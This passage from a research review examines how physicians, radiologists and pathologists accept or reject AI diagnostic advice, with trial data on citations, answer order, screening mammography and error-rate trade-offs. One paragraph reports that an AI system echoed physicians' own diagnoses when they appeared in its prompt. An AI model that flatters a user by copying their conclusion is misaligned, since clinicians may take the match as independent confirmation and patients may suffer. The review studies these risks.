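| Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right first answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

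The 92.0% has to be read with the RAIR above it. When CORA's answer seemed unsupported, physicians rejected it in nearly all the cases where it was wrong and they were right, but they also failed to adopt it in 33 of the 50 cases where it was right and they were wrong. Across the 75 cases in that column, they finished with the right answer 40 times, while copying CORA every time would have made them right 50 times. Weak citations seem to have made physicians stay with their own answer, whether or not it was right.

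It was reasonable to trust answers that seemed supported. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in at least one citation, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. The problem is the few wrong answers that come with a convincing passage. Chanda and colleagues think physicians often failed to distinguish a passage on the right topic from one that settled the question. In a hypothetical example, a passage might confirm that a drug clears a rash when the question was whether the drug is safe in pregnancy.

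However, we can't conclude that the citations caused the harmful switches. Chanda and colleagues recorded whether each answer seemed supported to the physicians, but did not control which answers did. A more believable wrong answer might persuade physicians even without a citation, and might also seem supported because it resembles something in a textbook. A physician who has begun to doubt her own answer may also be more willing to see support in the cited passage. The physicians had instructions to judge support separately from whether the answer was right, but they had already seen the answer.

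The groups are also small. The 34.8% comes from 23 decisions and has a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 53%. The gap between 34.8% and 92.0% is too wide to be due to chance alone, but the true gap could be much smaller than 57 points.

The experiment also can't show whether citations prevented more harmful switches than they caused, because no physician saw CORA's answers without citations. To find out, researchers would have to show physicians the same wrong answer with a passage that seems to support it, with one that contradicts it, and with none. Chanda and colleagues propose such an experiment, which would also include right answers.

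Clinicians may also treat citations differently at work. In the experiment, they had to rate every passage before continuing, but a busy physician may see that an answer has citations and never open them. Chanda and colleagues describe an earlier study in which citations, even randomly chosen ones, increased trust in a language model's answers among people without medical expertise. Chanda and colleagues also hid the titles of CORA's sources from the physicians, and seeing the name of a respected guideline might make a wrong answer even more convincing.

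### Answering before seeing the AI

Having a physician write down her diagnosis before she sees the AI's should limit anchoring, because the AI can't influence that first answer and she will notice if the two diagnoses differ. This takes more time, since she has to work through every case before getting any help.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own answers. The 70 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 read the AI's analysis first. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The system gave its own analysis and a critique comparing it with their answers, which they then kept or revised.

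Physicians who saw the AI first scored an average of 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The 3.0-point difference between the two groups' final scores could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9% better, which was statistically significant.

Everett and colleagues planted no errors in their trial and didn't report results separately for cases where the AI was right and wrong, so the trial did not measure how physicians responded to wrong advice. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so physicians who followed it closely would usually benefit. If seeing the AI's output first makes them follow it more closely, that order could do more harm in the few cases where the AI is wrong.

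The trial's closest measure of harm comes from the group that saw the AI second. In 12 of their 146 cases (8%), the score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell after they saw the AI's analysis, while in 52 it rose. Either bad advice or a physician's misreading of good advice could explain the falls. One physician in the other group caught the AI wrongly describing a temperature of 99.6 °F as a fever. Everett and colleagues leave the study of how physicians react to such errors to future research.

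The Milan mammography experiment showed six radiologists wrong AI advice either before or after they gave their own answer, and they followed it in about a third of readings in both cases. This gives little reason to expect that answering first offers much protection. The dermatology physicians and the endoscopists in Roser and colleagues' study also answered first, and they still gave up roughly a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

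When clinicians answer first, their answers can also influence the AI's if those answers are in the prompt. Everett and colleagues had instructed their system to analyse each case before considering the physician's diagnoses. But in a sample of 58 cases, when the prompt included the physician's three diagnoses, the AI's list contained all of them 48% of the time. When the prompt included no physician's diagnoses, the AI's list contained all three of another physician's diagnoses for the same case 3% of the time.

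An AI diagnosis adds little as a second opinion if it copies the physician's. If a physician has wrongly diagnosed pneumonia, and the AI lists pneumonia partly because she did, she may take the match as independent confirmation. A hospital could avoid this by withholding her diagnosis from the AI until it has produced its own.

### Tested changes and recommended ones

Only a few changes to the display have reduced errors when the AI was wrong. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, radiologists missed fewer cancers when the display included boxes, and ordered fewer unnecessary scans when they believed the AI's results would not be saved. Both findings come from only a few readings. Spitzer and colleagues tested many more radiologists and found that step-by-step reasoning worked better than a list of possible diagnoses. Accuracy cues also raised physicians' scores in the later trial by Qazi's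 group. None of these experiments tested drafted replies or notes, where clinicians often have to find the evidence of an error themselves.

Displaying confidence scores is still mainly a recommendation. Everett and colleagues suggest that future systems share well-calibrated confidence, meaning that answers labelled 70% likely are right about 70% of the time. A score can help a physician notice an error only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. The Johns Hopkins experiment displayed confidence scores between 65% and 94%, but the researchers chose them at random, so the scores were unrelated to whether the advice was right.

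Chanda and colleagues list three more designs worth testing. A system could warn physicians when its search found little relevant material, indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, or require an explicit check before physicians change their answers. The required check would slow down good changes as well as bad ones. In their experiment, it would have interrupted 110 switches from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

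## Whether the experiments predict errors in practice

To predict how many AI errors its clinicians will accept, a hospital needs to know how often its AI will be wrong and what share of the wrong outputs they will accept. A hospital can't get the AI's error rate from a reader study, because the researchers choose how many errors to include. The share that clinicians accept might be similar in ordinary practice, but there are reasons to expect it to be either lower or higher.

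### Why experiments may exaggerate the problem

In Cologne, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and in Nottingham the tool was wrong on 28 of 60 mammograms. Few hospitals would keep a product that failed so often, so clinicians in practice see fewer errors, and fewer patients suffer from them. But radiologists would accept the same share of errors whether the AI was wrong on one case in three or one in fifty, unless the error rate changed how carefully they checked.

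A more serious objection is that researchers who invent errors can attach them to cases clinicians would otherwise get right, where wrong advice can greatly reduce accuracy. Real AI systems tend to fail on cases that are also hard for people, and following wrong advice doesn't reduce accuracy when the clinician would have been wrong anyway.

Simulation can't fully explain the results. The Nottingham readers and the Munich residents used commercial products, and both groups did worse when the AI was wrong.

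Participants may also take less care in an experiment, where a missed cancer harms nobody. Researchers can't test this by planting dangerous errors in the care of real patients, so the evidence has to come from records of ordinary use.

### Why they may understate it

Participants know that someone will score their answers, so they may check AI output more carefully than they would at the end of a long shift. Some also know in advance that the AI makes mistakes, as the Australian medical students did.

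Errors may also be harder to notice when they are rare. In Rainey and colleagues' experiment, trust fell within three examinations when the AI was often wrong, which suggests that frequent errors make participants warier than they would be at work. None of these experiments tested the effect of rarity directly, by showing two groups the same wrong outputs and varying only the number of correct ones in between. Such a test would take a lot of reading, because a radiologist who sees one error in every 50 images has to read 1,000 images to see 20 errors.

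The experiments are also too short to show whether clinicians lose skill by relying on AI. Sánchez reviews a study in which endoscopists found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterward. Because the study compared two periods, something other than AI use may have caused the drop. If clinicians do lose skill, long-term users will find fewer of the abnormalities that the AI misses than participants in a short experiment do.

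### A pathology trial with few AI errors

A trial in Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had a much more realistic error rate. Eight pathologists at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou, China, diagnosed the same 658 cases twice, once with an AI system called PulmoFoundation and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Half the pathologists used the AI first. One of the four tasks was to decide whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there from another organ. The AI showed its predicted diagnosis without an explanation or confidence score, and the pathologists had no time limit.

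This produced 5,264 pairs of diagnoses, each by one pathologist on one case with and without AI. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. In 477 pairs, only the diagnosis with AI was right, and in 32 only the diagnosis without AI was right. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 pairs (2.3%), which divide as follows:

| AI wrong (120 pairs) | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 22 | 12 |
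| Wrong without AI | 4 | 82 |

Guo and colleagues report that adopting a wrong prediction caused harm in 12 pairs, or 0.2% of the total. They counted a pair only if the AI was wrong, the pathologist was right without it, and the diagnosis with AI matched the wrong prediction. The 12 pairs are therefore 10% of the 120 in which the AI was wrong. The pathologists were right without AI in only 34 of those 120, and they adopted the wrong prediction in 12 of those 34, or 35%. Dermatology physicians and endoscopists, who saw AI errors far more often, also gave up about a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

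The 0.2% is an estimate of how often the AI would mislead pathologists at Nanfang, if their ordinary cases resemble those in the trial. The 10%, the share of the AI's errors that still did harm, is more useful to a hospital where the AI is less accurate. If the AI were wrong on a tenth of its cases there and a tenth of those errors still did harm, it would harm 1% of all diagnoses, more than four times the share in the trial. PulmoFoundation may well be less accurate elsewhere. When the researchers tested whether it could tell from surgical samples if a tumour had started in the lung or spread there, its AUC was 0.09 lower at one outside hospital than at Nanfang, and 0.12 lower at another.

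Guo and colleagues also report that pathologists adopted the AI's wrong prediction in 93 of the 120 pairs (77.5%). That figure overstates the AI's influence, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist was also wrong without AI. Three of the four tasks had only two possible answers, so when the AI was wrong on those tasks, any pathologist who was also wrong necessarily gave the same answer.

Some of the 12 may reflect ordinary variation between readings, because in four other pairs the pathologist was wrong alone but right when shown the wrong prediction. The net loss was therefore eight correct diagnoses. The 120 pairs also come from only 15 cases, each diagnosed by eight people, and another 15 cases might have given a very different rate. The trial is therefore weak evidence that rare errors mislead clinicians about as often as frequent ones. The pathologists also did not learn the true diagnoses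 during the trial, so they could judge the AI's reliability only by how often it agreed with them.

The difficulty of those 15 cases supports the objection about case selection. Thirteen were in the third of cases that the pathologists found hardest without AI, and none were in the easiest third. Most of the AI's errors were therefore on cases where the pathologists gave few right answers on their own, so wrong advice had few right answers to change.

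All 15 errors were also among the 242 cases in which the AI was least confident, but the pathologists never saw its confidence. A warning on each of those 242 cases would have flagged every error, along with 227 correct predictions.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

The pathologists in Guangzhou knew that their diagnoses would not affect a patient. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined AI advice in ordinary care at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. They could press a button in the record system to send the patient's details, without a name, to GPT-4o for advice on diagnosis and treatment. They used the tool in 36,670 consultations between July and September 2024.

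A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations, comparing the clinician's notes before and after the advice. They judged that the advice included a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 of them (7.8%).

| What the clinician did with harmful advice | Consultations |
|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 25 (22%) |
| Followed it partly | 42 (37%) |
| Did not follow it | 48 (42%) |

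Harmful advice affected the final notes in 67 consultations, or 58% of those with harmful advice and 4.6% of all those reviewed. In one of them, the clinician prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice (58% versus 22%). The comparison is probably misleading, because a clinician had to change her plan to act on beneficial advice but may only have had to keep it to follow harmful advice. When the researchers re-examined the 37 cases that the panel had flagged as major safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then kept her plan counted as following harmful advice, although she would probably have done the same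 without AI. Like the 77.5% in the pathology trial, the 58% therefore includes mistakes the clinician had already made as well as mistakes the AI caused.

The count of harmful advice also depends on the reviewers, since one of them raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. The study had no comparison group of consultations without AI, so it can't show how many mistakes the advice added or prevented overall.

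This study's strength is that the clinicians were treating real patients under normal time pressure, and the panel reviewed the records only afterwards. Agweyu and colleagues therefore expect little of the Hawthorne effect, the change in people's behaviour when they know they are being studied. Even when responsible for real patients, the clinicians did not reject all the harmful advice. It is still unknown whether that responsibility made them more careful than participants in an experiment, because nobody has tested the same clinicians on the same errors in both settings. The UC Davis pilot of an AI scribe also took place in working clinics, but it didn't track whether errors remained in the signed notes.

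### From older software to the screening trials

Clinicians can accept many of an AI system's errors and still perform better overall with it than without it, so its effect on patients also depends on how much it improves clinicians' other decisions. The most evidence on this comes from breast screening.

The older marking software, CAD, is a reason for caution, because its approval and wide use did not show that radiologists read more accurately with it. In Pesapane, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, a Milan breast radiologist recalls that US clinics adopted CAD widely after regulators approved it and insurers began to pay for it. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

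Newer AI has done better, and the strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI sent mammograms with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two, and the radiologists could also see its output as they read. Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 without it, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

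The trial's final result concerns interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. A cancer that the AI leaves unmarked and the radiologist then overlooks may later appear as an interval cancer. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio (0.65 to 1.18) makes an increase of more than about 18% unlikely. Any cancers that radiologists missed through over-reliance were therefore too few to cause a large overall rise.

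MASAI doesn't show how often radiologists noticed a cancer that the AI had missed. They may have overlooked more of the cancers the AI missed while finding more of those it detected. The benefit is also less clear than the detection rates suggest. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused illness. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how often screening found harmless cancers.

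Screening programmes in Korea, Germany and Denmark have also found more cancers with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports the Korean results, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports the German and Danish ones.

| Programme | Cancers per 1,000 without AI | Cancers per 1,000 with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI) | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| South Korea (AI-STREAM) | 5.01 | 5.70 |
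| Germany (PRAIM) | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Denmark | 7.0 | 8.2 |

The Swedish trial randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with or without AI, and the Korean study compared readings with and without AI for the same women. The German and Danish studies did neither, so differences between the groups of women could explain part of the increase in those studies.

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). Hospitals therefore may not have to show radiologists the AI's output while they read. Hiding it prevents radiologists from following the AI's errors during the reading, although the AI's result could still influence any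 later discussion of the case.

### General radiologists who read like specialists

In July 2026, the journal *Radiology* published a study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists who used DeepHealth's AI. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that the AI raised the general radiologists' cancer detection rate to a level similar to the specialists'. DeepHealth's own account, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), gives an adjusted increase from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations.

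Hall calls the study prospective, but a conference abstract on DeepHealth's website that appears to use the same data, *Multistage AI driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, describes a comparison of two periods. The general radiologists read 235,272 mammograms with older, non-AI CAD between September 2021 and May 2022, and 130,539 with the new system between August and December 2022. At the reported rates, they would have found about 160 more cancers in the second period with the new system than with the old one. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, including the time since their last mammogram, but patients weren't randomly assigned, so some other change between the periods could have contributed to the increase.

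The study appeared a week after the Nottingham experiment. Pesapane writes that one study shows AI "closing a gap" and the other shows it "closing our eyes", and argues that the human reader accounts for the difference. A simpler explanation is that the Nottingham readers' fall in sensitivity applies only to cancers the AI missed, while the DeepHealth figures cover every mammogram. The same group of radiologists could produce both results.

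### When the gains outweigh the losses

The two kinds of result fit into one formula:

Net change in accuracy = (share of cases where the AI is right × gain on those cases) − (share where it is wrong × loss on those cases)

In the pathology trial, the pathologists' accuracy rose 8.8 points (from 84.5% to 93.3%) when the AI was right and fell 6.7 points (from 28.3% to 21.7%) when it was wrong. Because the AI was right in 97.7% of the pairs, the gain added about 8.6 points to overall accuracy and the loss subtracted about 0.15, which accounts for the overall improvement of 8.5 points.

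The AI does more harm than good once its error rate exceeds this limit:

Break-even error rate = gain ÷ (gain + loss)

In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the limit was about one case in five. If another AI system raised clinicians' accuracy by 2 points when it was right and lowered it by 30 points when it was wrong, its limit would be 2 ÷ (2 + 30), or about 6%. The table shows the effect over 10,000 cases.

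| AI error rate | Extra right answers where the AI is right | Right answers lost where the AI is wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 300 | −120 |
| 5% | 190 | 150 | +40 |
| 2% | 196 | 60 | +136 |
| 1% | 198 | 30 | +168 |

The clinicians in this example are equally easy to mislead in every row. The AI errs one-fifth as often in the last row as in the second, so the number of right answers lost falls from 150 to 30. A more accurate system therefore reduces the total harm even if the miss rate stays the same.

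If clinicians also check less carefully when errors are rare, lowering the AI's error rate reduces harm by less. For example, if the AI's errors lowered clinicians' accuracy by 60 points instead of 30 at a 1% error rate, clinicians would lose 60 right answers per 10,000 cases, still far fewer than the 150 lost at 5%. A small improvement in the AI is easier to cancel out. If the error rate fell only from 5% to 4%, clinicians would still lose 150 right answers if the drop in accuracy grew from 30 to 37.5 points.

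A hospital also can't assume that an AI system will be as accurate there as in its developers' tests. Sánchez describes a sepsis model, already in clinical use, whose AUC was only 0.63 in an independent test, where guessing would score 0.5. Even an accurate AI doesn't guarantee that physicians who use it will perform better. In a randomized trial that he reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92% for diagnostic reasoning, but physicians with access to it scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance.

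The formula also counts every mistake equally. Suppose that in the last row of the table, the 198 extra right answers are healthy women spared a recall and the 30 lost right answers are missed cancers, for a net gain of 168 right answers. If a hospital considers one missed cancer as bad as 10 unnecessary recalls, the missed cancers are as bad as 300 unnecessary recalls. That outweighs the 198 recalls avoided, so the AI has done more harm than good.
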